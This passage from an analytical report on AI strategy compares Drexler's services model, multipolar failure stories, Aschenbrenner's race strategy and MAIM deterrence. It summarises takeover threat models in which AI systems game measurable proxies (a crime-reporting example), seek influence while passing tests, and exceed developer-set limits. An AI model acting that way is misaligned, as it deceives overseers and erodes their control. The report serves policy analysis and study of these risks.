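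Current AI agents fit Drexler's model in some ways. Companies sell them as services, usually give them tasks with a defined end, and update them by releasing new versions. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) explicitly allowed for stable agents that carry out tasks. The agents it called unnecessary were ones that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals.

But commercial agents show that customers value autonomy more than Drexler's early argument suggested. One general model may plan a project, write the code and check the result, making many decisions that nobody reviews. This makes it harder to see the separate, testable parts that were supposed to make services safe. Giving an agent a task with an end does not guarantee bounded behaviour either, and in several incidents in 2026 agents went beyond the limits their developers had set. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence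 against Drexler's model, because almost any agent that completes a task for a customer can be called a service. The more useful test is whether people can inspect and restrict the agent's intermediate steps, which is harder with long-running agents.

### The deciding assumption

The deciding assumption in Drexler's case is that services can defend against agents. If he is wrong about demand, and agents are so useful that every company runs them, his conclusion still holds as long as the defences work, since he argues that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values. But if no defence can stop a hostile agent, a single reckless team could cause a disaster even if agents offer no advantage over services, because he expects somebody to build one anyway.

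Drexler's claim that agents are unnecessary still matters, because it is his main reason for expecting services to come first. The defences take time to design and deploy, and he assumes this can happen before a capable opponent exists. If powerful agents arrive at the same time as powerful services, the defenders may have the right technology but not enough time to use it. Companies already sell autonomous agents, while the worldwide defences he describes are still a proposal.

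The same assumption determines whether his model favours spreading advanced AI or restricting it. If the defences work, many companies and states can have advanced AI, provided they cooperate on security. If the defences fail, the danger grows with every person who can have an agent built, which favours restricting access. A single developer could restrict access, but so could several developers under strict common rules, since only the ability to build a dangerous agent has to be scarce.

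## Stories in which many AI systems fail together

Drexler wants defences that can stop a hostile agent, but these would help much less in a disaster with no attacker, where thousands of AI systems do roughly what their owners ask and people still lose control of the outcome. Three accounts describe how people could lose control gradually while many companies and governments use advanced AI. They disagree about whether individual systems must be misaligned for this to happen.

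### Systems that pursue what people can measure

The earliest is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He assumes that developers have failed to build AI systems that try to do what their users intend. In his first story, developers train AI by trial and error, which works best on goals that are easy to measure, so it is easier to train an AI to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Each system in effect pursues a high score on a substitute for the real goal, and none needs to have a secret plan.

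Suppose a city asks an AI to reduce complaints about crime. The system improves patrols, then finds that discouraging complaints works too. Officials notice and add a survey of how safe people feel, and the system learns to make people feel safe. The officials can keep correcting it as long as they understand its methods. Once they don't, they need another AI to judge whether the measures are honest, but its developers have also trained it on results they could measure. Relying on this second AI removes human control, because the officials still set the targets but can no longer tell whether meeting them does any good.

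Christiano expects the same thing to happen in business, investment and lawmaking. People would get richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

His second story involves systems that want influence for its own sake. Such systems would do well in training, since being useful is a good way to gain influence, and tests for good behaviour might mainly select systems that are good at passing tests. Most would behave well until a war, cyberattack or natural disaster caused some automated systems to fail. Others would then have less reason to cooperate with institutions that were breaking down, and the failures would spread. They wouldn't need to plan this together, because the same change in incentives would affect them all.

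Christiano presents both stories as what happens if people fail to solve alignment, and he puts less weight on the number of developers. If takeoff were fast, he would expect basically the same problems inside a single AI lab.

### Firms that stop needing people

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, blames competition for the disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that refuse fall behind. The most automated companies trade with one another in materials, construction and energy until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are so cheap that regulators struggle to show that the companies have harmed anyone. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

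Critch tells several versions of this story. Software replaces managers first in one and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate too and regulators demand better reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards every route to faster production.

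Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues whichever participants carry out each step. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that a market's roles and rules are a better guide to such processes than the behaviour of particular firms. Critch therefore thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not be enough.

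A simplified example with invented numbers shows how competition could have this effect even if every system were loyal. Two firms make building materials, and each has an AI manager that honestly serves the firm's owners.

1. The owners approve every large contract. If both firms do this, each earns 10.
2. One firm drops the approvals and closes deals in minutes. It earns 12 and its rival earns 3. If both drop them, each earns 7, because they undercut each other and make more mistakes. Dropping approvals pays whatever the rival does. Each AI tells its owners this, and warns them that it will sometimes make decisions they would have rejected. They go ahead.
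3. Both firms replace their staff with robots and buy from suppliers that have done the same.
4. Automated firms become one another's main customers. They could now keep running if every household stopped buying and every human worker went on strike.

The owners give up supervision in the second step, but they can resume it if they accept lower profits. The fourth step is much harder to reverse because it removes everyone else's leverage. Strikes and boycotts no longer work, and a government that closed the firms would lose the goods and taxes it depends on. An owner who brought back approvals would lose business to firms that hadn't. Christiano similarly argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to an enormous number of AI systems, those systems could collectively stop them from reversing the decision.

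The example doesn't fully explain how losing control would lead to extinction. A loyal manager would presumably make sure its owners had drinking water. If every firm stayed loyal, the more likely result would be a small group of comfortable owners and a large population with no power. Extinction would require competition to make even the owners' survival too expensive to protect, or the systems to drift from their owners' wishes as supervision weakened. Critch's story seems to include some drift, since he describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training. It is therefore partly a story about ordinary misalignment, and it doesn't prove that perfectly aligned systems would cause extinction.

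### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting, buying or striking. Institutions also have to take some account of people because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. In the US, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI does most of the work, workers will earn less and have less to spend, so companies will have less reason to produce what workers want.

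In this account, people lose influence because managers, officials and consumers each find it worthwhile to replace a human with a machine. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks, and the systems need no shared goal or desire for power.

The same thing can happen to a state. Governments that need skilled workers and willing soldiers have reasons to provide education and political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-funded state to countries that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to citizens because they depend less on taxpayers. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, but a government with automated forces would not face that risk. Elections might continue, but a leader who ignored the result would have less to lose. The crucial point is when the state can fund and defend itself without its citizens.

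Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems could spread an ideology, it could survive without living followers.

Using one institution to correct another can create a new dependence. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would rely on the state for their living while the state relied on them for very little. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the solution to the economic problem would depend on the state remaining well disposed toward people. They list taxes on AI revenue among possible remedies, but argue that redistribution can't be the only safeguard.

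They also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people grow richer but make fewer of the decisions that shape the world. In the severe one, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems use these more profitably. The milder kind would be easy to miss, since economic growth could look excellent throughout.

### How this differs from a race

Racing between AI developers threatens their safety work, but Critch and Kulveit describe competition that continues after that work has succeeded. They are concerned with the companies and governments that use AI, which have reasons to supervise it less and employ fewer people even if every system does what its user wants. Slowing down the developers would not remove those reasons.

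This makes the danger hard to fit into the two-factor calculation of risk, since people could lose control even if the chance of a misaligned system were zero. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's hope that aligned systems would contain misaligned ones doesn't help either, because there may be no misaligned system to contain, and the aligned ones may be doing the damage.

Stories in which many AI systems fail together also change which actors matter. A single developer could license one well-aligned model to ten thousand competing firms, and those firms could still form a production web. The developer could prevent this by limiting what its customers do, such as by requiring human approval for large contracts, but a regulator could impose the same rule on the customers of five developers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss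 of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. It places much of the remedy after development, in managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs.

### Whether aligned AI could negotiate a way out

Critch's argument has a weakness if the AI systems are really aligned. A loyal manager that could see its firm heading towards an outcome its owners would hate should warn them, then propose a deal to the other firm's manager. In the example above, each firm earns 10 if both keep human approval and 7 if neither does, so they should make an agreement if negotiating and monitoring it cost each firm less than 3. A firm that cheats while its rival complies earns 12 instead of 10, so a penalty above 2 would make cheating unprofitable.

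AI could make such agreements much cheaper by drafting terms and checking compliance without revealing trade secrets. Governments might have to relax competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals that limit competition. With those changes, many firms could use advanced AI without forcing one another to give up control.

Looking after people might also cost firms very little. Suppose a firm's growth rate is proportional to the share of income it reinvests. By the time a firm that reinvests everything has grown 10,000-fold, one that spends 5% on people has grown about 6,300-fold (10,000^0.95), so it is 63% as large. A firm that spends 40% has grown only about 250-fold and is 2.5% as large. Feeding and housing people would probably become cheap in a very rich economy. Having people check every important decision might remain a large burden, because it mainly slows firms down. Aligned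 AI could therefore protect people's living standards more easily than their control over decisions.

Easier bargaining also helps only people who have something to offer. The two managers would negotiate for their owners, and a worker whose labour nobody needs could offer them little. The agreements would have to come before the fourth step, while workers, consumers and voters still mattered to the firms. Automated firms could use better bargaining tools to trade with one another and leave everyone else out. In Critch's story, they get ahead partly because they negotiate quickly.

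If agreements were easy to negotiate and enforce, Critch's case against diffusion would probably reverse, provided that the agreements covered all the major competitors and came early enough. Kulveit and colleagues' case would weaken much less, because it depends on whether people can keep influence over institutions that no longer need them, and even a government without rivals could stop needing its citizens. Christiano's stories would hardly change, because misaligned systems would be doing the bargaining, and his verdict depends on whether people solve alignment.

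### Whether governments could step in

Governments are more powerful than companies and could act without every firm's consent. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works at OpenAI and Harvard, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that if AI caused economic pain for most voters, a democratic government would have to respond. He thinks a "permanent underclass" is untenable as long as democracy survives. Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more broadly in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline, such as political movements, conflict and changes in public opinion.

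Jedlička has a good point that very little goes wrong for the companies in these stories. But he overstates it, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička expects resistance to make the future less predictable, possibly through serious social conflict, but he doesn't predict that it would make things safe.

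Barak's argument is convincing for the early stages, when governments still need voters' taxes and cooperation. It is weaker later, because it assumes that democracy survives, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to undermine democracy. Barak too worries that AI could erode democratic checks, and wants courts, legislatures, the press and ordinary citizens to have their own strong AI so they can monitor the government.

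Competition between states is a harder problem. A country that requires human approval for important decisions may lose business and military power to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may end up as those whose people have the least influence. National regulation would therefore need the support of an international agreement. A few large economies might be enough to start one if they could restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

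### What the authors recommend

None of the three accounts recommends handing advanced AI to a single company or state. Critch wants less competitive pressure and more cooperation among companies and states, alongside work on aligning individual systems. He does think self-replicating factories may be more likely with many competing powers than with one. A single power would also prevent his "flash war" scenario, in which two countries threaten each other with all-out retaliation and a faulty warning system starts a war, whether a machine or a misinformed officer gives the order. But Critch blames the countries' distrust of each other and their lack of any way to de-escalate, which they could address without merging.

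Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people are losing, limiting what AI may decide or own, improving democratic institutions, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary, because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more profit it costs them. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A single government would escape foreign competition, but it would gain the independence from its citizens that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

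Christiano comes closest to arguing for fewer systems. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he agreed with an audience member that people would have a better chance of understanding AI if there were fewer systems and more human work went into each. He added that some risk would remain even without the factors that make the situation worse. Fewer developers would not necessarily mean fewer systems, however, because a monopolist could deploy millions of them.

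Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess" of many problems rather than a single event. He is still wary of measures that reduce competition among AI providers, because he thinks rule by a small unelected group would also be a bad outcome.

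## The strategy of a decisive national lead

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that keeps people in charge may lose power to one that does not. One response is to get so far ahead that caution becomes affordable. This is roughly what Leopold Aschenbrenner wants for the US and its allies in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He says his main claim is a forecast that the US government will take over the development of superintelligence, but the series also contains a strategy, which rests on seven premises:

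1. By about 2027, AI systems will be able to do the work of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner called this "strikingly plausible".
2. Hundreds of millions of copies will then do a decade's worth of research on algorithms in about a year, which will lead to superintelligence.
3. The first country to have superintelligence will have a "decisive military advantage".
4. China can compete, and a dictatorship that won could make its rule permanent.
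5. A lead disappears if a rival can steal the leading models or the methods behind them.
6. Only a project led by the US government can provide enough security and a trustworthy chain of command.
7. A country that is far enough ahead can slow down at critical moments to work on alignment.

The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* concludes that the democracies need a healthy lead, "say 2 years", and should be ready to "cash in" parts of it for safety.

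### From trend lines to military dominance

Aschenbrenner's timeline extrapolates from three trends. He estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making that computing power about three times as effective each year. He also counted on "unhobbling", his term for removing practical limits on models, for example by giving them tools and turning chatbots into agents. Between 2019 and 2023, models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to those of a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by the end of 2027. Progress in programming fits this forecast. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in 2026 that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. But the second premise also requires systems that can choose experiments and judge the results.

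The military argument relies on the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition had a 20 to 30 year technological lead over an Iraqi army of similar size. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. If takeoff is very fast, a few months might be enough. He expects the leading country to be able to locate submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and shoot down whatever the enemy launches, so even a nuclear arsenal would not deter that country.

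Katzke and Futerman point out that this strategy requires military capability to improve enough to defeat nuclear retaliation, and to do so very suddenly, because rivals could otherwise keep up through projects of their own. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* goes further and says neither side is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony, because there may be no breakthrough that one country can keep to itself. If so, the US could stay ahead for years without being able to dictate terms.

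Aschenbrenner expected China to compete by building more and by stealing American algorithms. He thought its domestic chips, which cost perhaps two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, were good enough, and that electricity would be the tighter constraint. China had added about as much generating capacity in a decade as the US has in total. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) instead treats a shortage of chips as the main constraint on Chinese companies. It cites an analysis estimating that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027.

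According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close by smuggling chips, using data centres abroad and training on the outputs of American models. It estimates the American lead at several months or more. Anthropic competes with these developers, so it has a commercial interest in the restrictions it recommends. But its estimate is a problem for the strategy, since several months is much less than two years.

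Theft could wipe out even a long lead. A finished model is a file, and a rival that copied an automated AI researcher could immediately begin its own takeoff. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner reports a security expert's view that China could probably steal such a model even after a crash security programme by private companies, and that getting the probability below 10% would more or less require a government project.

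Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the leading American AI companies to merge, and in *The Project* he predicts that they will do so by 2027 or 2028, more or less voluntarily. They might form a joint venture that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, with Britain, Japan and other allies contributing people and supplies. He trusts the constitutional checks on a government more than he trusts a company's chief executive. Whether any winner would behave well is a separate dispute.

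### Spending the lead

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner says that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, but he thinks the problem is solvable. In his plan, developers first align systems slightly more capable than themselves, for example by having AI assistants point out suspicious parts of another system's work for people to check. If these systems prove trustworthy, millions of copies of them then work out how to align their far more capable successors.

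Automated researchers would work quickly, so a pause of a few months might allow years' worth of ordinary research. A two-year lead could therefore help a lot, provided that people can tell whether the automated researchers are doing honest work. Aschenbrenner admits that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research because its progress is harder to measure. He wants protection in case alignment fails, such as isolated data centres and constant monitoring, but he doubts that these would contain a true superintelligence.

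Developers with a larger lead can pause for longer without falling behind. Suppose that developers in the middle of takeoff want six more months to check that the next system is safe. With a two-year lead, they can wait and still be 18 months ahead. With a two-month lead, they would end up four months behind, so they would probably carry on and hope the system is safe.

But Aschenbrenner also needs this lead to bargain with China. He wants the US to offer a deal once it is clear that the US will win, which works only while the lead is visibly large. If the US has already spent 18 months of the lead on alignment, it has six months left, and China has less reason to accept. He could reply that six months would still be decisive in a fast takeoff. But then China would know that a slightly longer American pause could let it win, and it would have a strong reason to hurry.

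### A coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a milder version in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would get ahead by securing its supply chain and limiting its rivals' access to chips. It would then offer a growing group of countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. Katzke and Futerman quote his hope that the coalition would achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the democracies' dominance when the Soviet Union collapsed.

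Aschenbrenner proposes a similar bargain, modelled partly on Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Other countries would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise that the US would not use it to attack them. The main difference is that Amodei's plan does not need a single national project, since several American companies could share the frontier as long as China stayed behind them.

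Amodei's emphasis has changed since then. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a January 2026 essay in which he says that China is several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips and that there is no reason to help it during the critical period. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes* summarises the same essay as a call for democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

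In May, Anthropic called for an American lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through tighter export controls and action against the copying of American models. It argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. It also disliked the word "race" because it expects a contest with no finish line. Aschenbrenner's strategy depends much more on a single period in which one side gains a permanent lead.

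By September 2026, Amodei wanted the frontier to move more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation, according to a report that month by the news agency ANI. This departs from a plan whose main aim was to stay ahead, but it is compatible with keeping a lead, because American companies could agree to slow down by less than their advantage over China. Aschenbrenner had also said that Western companies would need to coordinate before any of them could use its lead to slow down. Global cooperation would make the lead less necessary, because rivals would slow down too.

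### How a race could defeat its purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind a race and argue that a country would have to survive three dangers to win it.

The first danger is war. A government that believes superintelligence will leave it defenceless has a reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps through sabotage or a limited strike. Rivals of the US might not attack if they did not understand the stakes, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. The US could try to keep the project secret, but the enormous data centres would be hard to hide. Rivals might also hold back if they thought they could win, but then the US would not have a commanding lead. Such a lead therefore makes an attack more likely. Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives for first strikes, and worries that the race will coincide with a Chinese invasion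 of Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also concludes that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely quickly, which is also when control would be hardest. A system that could defeat another superpower's military could also threaten its own makers. Aschenbrenner's premises about military advantage and alignment are therefore in tension, because a faster takeoff makes a lead matter more but leaves people less time to notice mistakes. He answers that the leader can pause, so the objection defeats his argument only if the pause would have to last longer than the lead.

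The third danger is that the project succeeds and its controllers gain so much power at home that liberal democracy does not survive.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, criticised the coalition strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, and that everybody loses as soon as anyone builds uncontrollable AI, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner is better off than the loser. He wanted the US and China each to impose binding safety standards on its own companies out of self-interest, and to develop AI tools that people can control. This would not persuade Aschenbrenner, who thinks alignment is solvable in time. But if Tegmark is right, Amodei's milder plan fails along with Aschenbrenner's, because a generous offer to other countries is useless once the coalition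 has lost control of its own AI.

### If the rival races anyway

The best reply to these objections is that China may build superintelligence whatever the US does, in which case American restraint would only let China get there first. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also see that a lag of a few months might be permanent, and either could cheat by starting a secret crash project. Nuclear arms control was more stable because the US and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden ones would have made little difference.

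Katzke and Futerman think he misjudges the incentives. They argue that states would prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if they expected others to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country. Racing against a rival that holds back is worth 7, because the winner still risks war and losing control of its AI. If both race, each gets 3, and a country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Holding back is then better if the rival is less than 50% likely to race. If racing alone were worth 12, racing would be better whatever the rival did.

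A country's own behaviour affects whether its rivals expect a race. An American project that openly aimed at permanent military superiority would give Beijing good reason to expect one. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary uses of AI. That seems optimistic, since companies train commercial models on the same chips and in the same data centres that such a project would use.

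Even if China is certain to race, that does not mean the US should go as fast as possible. The US can extend its lead by slowing China down or by speeding up. Export controls and better security slow China down without reducing the time American developers have for alignment. Speeding up brings dangerous systems closer and may make China speed up too. Anthropic's recommendations mostly aim to slow China down, and Katzke and Futerman say the US can preserve a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

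### Whether winning would help

A lead protects people from misaligned AI only if alignment needs less extra time than the lead provides. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment needs less than two extra months, a 40% chance that it needs between two months and two years, and a 30% chance that it needs longer. A two-month lead would then have a 30% chance of being enough, and a two-year lead a 70% chance. On these invented odds, Aschenbrenner is right to care so much about the size of the lead, provided that the US would use all of it for alignment if necessary.

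If alignment needs ten extra years and nothing else changes, a two-year lead gives the US a choice between building a misaligned superintelligence and letting China do so two years later. Winning the race would not prevent an AI takeover, and racing would bring it closer. The lead could still help if the US used it to make China stop. The US would have to do this before the lead ran out, with AI systems that it could still control but that were powerful enough to make China accept. It would then have to halt its own project for ten years too.

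Changing China's attitude has a smaller effect. Even if alignment can be solved within the time the lead provides, as Aschenbrenner expects, and China is willing to sign an agreement, his objection remains, because he worries about cheating even when both sides understand the danger. If inspectors could also detect cheating, both countries could pause without losing their relative positions, and the case for racing would be much weaker. Aschenbrenner would probably still want the US to keep some lead, as insurance and because he does not want a dictatorship to have equal power. But he already wants the US to offer China a deal, so a reliable agreement would mostly mean offering it sooner.

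The strategy therefore depends mainly on alignment taking less time than the lead lasts. If it takes longer, winning the race cannot prevent a takeover unless the winner can also impose a halt. China's willingness to agree to a halt matters most in that case, because it determines whether the two governments could stop together or would have to force each other to stop. If the lead is only several months, as Anthropic's estimate suggests, even one extra year of alignment work could be too long.

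## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the risk that rivals will attack a superintelligence project as a reason not to start one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments base a deterrence policy on that risk, and calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and this expectation should discourage every state from trying.

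The argument shares Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence could bring military dominance, even over a nuclear power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes the same case to American readers by reversing the roles. In its scenario, Beijing is ahead and close to building AI that can improve itself, and Washington has to decide what to do.

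Hendrycks and his colleagues most want to deter what they call an "intelligence recursion", the fully automated AI research that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner also expect to drive takeoff.

States would respond first with espionage, then with covert sabotage that spoils training runs, then with open cyberattacks, and finally with physical attacks on data centres. Barnett and Scher describe a similar escalation that includes tampering with a rival's model and destroying the supply chain for its chips. They think such a regime may arise by default. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states would be tempted to sabotage one another whatever anyone recommends, and they present MAIM as a way to make this less chaotic.

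To do that, governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable and how they would respond. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Over time they would add verification, such as chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to give states some years to build a more reliable system of checks. *AI 2040* also backs its slowdown with a threat to destroy computing power.

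### Who would have advanced AI

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks and his colleagues fear that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make catastrophic attacks much easier. They want governments to track advanced chips somewhat as they track material for nuclear weapons, companies to guard their model weights, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse. To stay competitive, the US would make more of its own AI chips, because it depends heavily on Taiwan for them, and would bring AI into its economy and armed forces.

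They call the combination the Multipolar Strategy, but it is multipolar only among states. Several great powers would keep roughly comparable AI, while far fewer people below the state level could use its most dangerous abilities. The strategy does not specify how many AI companies each country should have.

Nonproliferation requires data centres secure enough to keep out criminals, but deterrence requires that a rival government be able to inspect or disable them. Aschenbrenner would instead lock down American labs, against China in particular. A country that followed his advice would protect its lead, but under MAIM its rivals might take the new security as a sign that it was about to race.

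### A rival's mistake as a threat

Hendrycks and his colleagues think an intelligence recursion might produce a system that nobody can control, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human oversight. The danger would cross borders, so even an ally would have reason to interfere. A rival's superintelligence would threaten everyone else's survival even if the rival kept control of it, and the rival's own survival as well if it lost control.

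States therefore have a motive for sabotage whether alignment is easy or hard, which makes the argument less sensitive to alignment difficulty than Aschenbrenner's. In the formula from the start of the report, deterrence lowers P(failure) by delaying the most dangerous kind of research, but it does little about P(disaster given failure). Once a misaligned system has copied itself elsewhere, bombing the data centre where it began might achieve nothing. Several states would also continue ordinary AI development, and any of them could build a misaligned system by a slower method.

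### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because each could launch a devastating strike even after being hit. Under MAIM, the threatened response comes before the harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and therefore think critics are wrong to test MAIM against every condition of nuclear deterrence. For example, they say sabotage can discourage a race even if the victim never learns who carried it out.

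The difference matters for the size of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preserving the balance of power is worth 50 to a state, dominating its rivals is worth 100, and having its project sabotaged is worth 40. If sabotage succeeds with probability p, racing is worth

100(1 − p) + 40p = 100 − 60p.

Racing is better than preserving the balance unless the chance of sabotage, p, is above 83%. In the nuclear case, if an unanswered first strike is also worth 100 and retaliation reduces the attacker's payoff by 1,000, striking is worth 100 − 1,100p, where p is now the chance of retaliation. A 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a strike. Nuclear deterrence can work even when retaliation is very uncertain because the punishment is so severe, whereas sabotage mostly sends the racer back to where it was.

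Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. They were writing for RAND, an American research organisation that works on defence policy. Their argument makes this problem look worse, because in the example being sabotaged would then also be worth 50, and racing would be the better bet unless sabotage was certain to work. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that an attack would harm a determined rival too little to deter it.

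Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't have to require a halt. If rivals threaten to sabotage only especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, a state can give up those methods and keep the rest of its AI programme, so it has something to lose. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, and its behaviour would warn everyone else. This is a good answer to the claim that halting and being sabotaged are equivalent. The gamble remains, though, because a state that expects dominance to be worth far more than 100 will accept worse odds.

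Fear of misalignment would strengthen deterrence more. If a successful race carried a 2% chance of losing control, and that outcome counted as a loss of 1,000, sabotage would need to work only 74% of the time to deter racing. At a 5% chance, racing would be worse than keeping the balance even without sabotage, as long as rivals also held back. Leaders who take misalignment seriously are therefore much easier to deter, so the threat of sabotage mainly has to stop those who dismiss it.

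### Seeing what a rival is doing

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states could not observe one another well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can look for chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much and are harder to see. Arnold cites DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which cost much less than its American counterparts and surprised senior US officials. At least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models when he wrote, often at several sites, and Chinese labs are harder for outsiders to penetrate. A state close to building superintelligence would also have a strong reason to spread false information suggesting that it was far behind.

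With poor information, the US might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and act too late. Because the second mistake could be permanent, a frightened government would accept many mistaken attacks to avoid it. Suppose it thinks that domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the crisis that follows a strike, and that the strike would work. It should then attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival is about to break through. If its estimates are accurate, nine in ten attacks at that threshold would hit a project that was not about to break through.

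Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They think their proposals would help, because states that could inspect one another's data centres would have less need to guess, and a cyberattack low on the ladder does less damage than a missile if the guess is wrong. They are right that governments would be suspicious even without the doctrine. But Arnold points out that some of the inspection tools do not exist yet, and that the spying meant to reassure a state could also help it steal the technology. Until the tools work, states following the doctrine would have to act on the kind of evidence that Arnold thinks will mislead them.

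MAIM also slightly favors fewer projects within each country, because one large project is easier to watch than twelve scattered ones. But a government that merged its companies might appear to be preparing a bid for dominance.

### Where the line is

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask which step should trigger Chinese sabotage if the US moves gradually towards superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that no particular level of AI ability automatically gives one country supremacy, because supremacy depends on how far ahead that country is. China would therefore have little to fear from American superintelligence if its own AI was always nearly as good.

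Hendrycks and Khoja argue that disruption is clearly justified once a rival begins an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. They also say deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. For example, American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test it.

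Ambiguity works in that example partly because nobody needs to attack a power grid as part of normal business. AI companies, however, want to automate their research and can do so gradually. A lab where AI does 95% of the work and people approve the results may be only slightly slower than a fully automated one. If the line is set at full autonomy, a state can get most of the benefit without crossing it, but an earlier line would cover a large part of the commercial industry.

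### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

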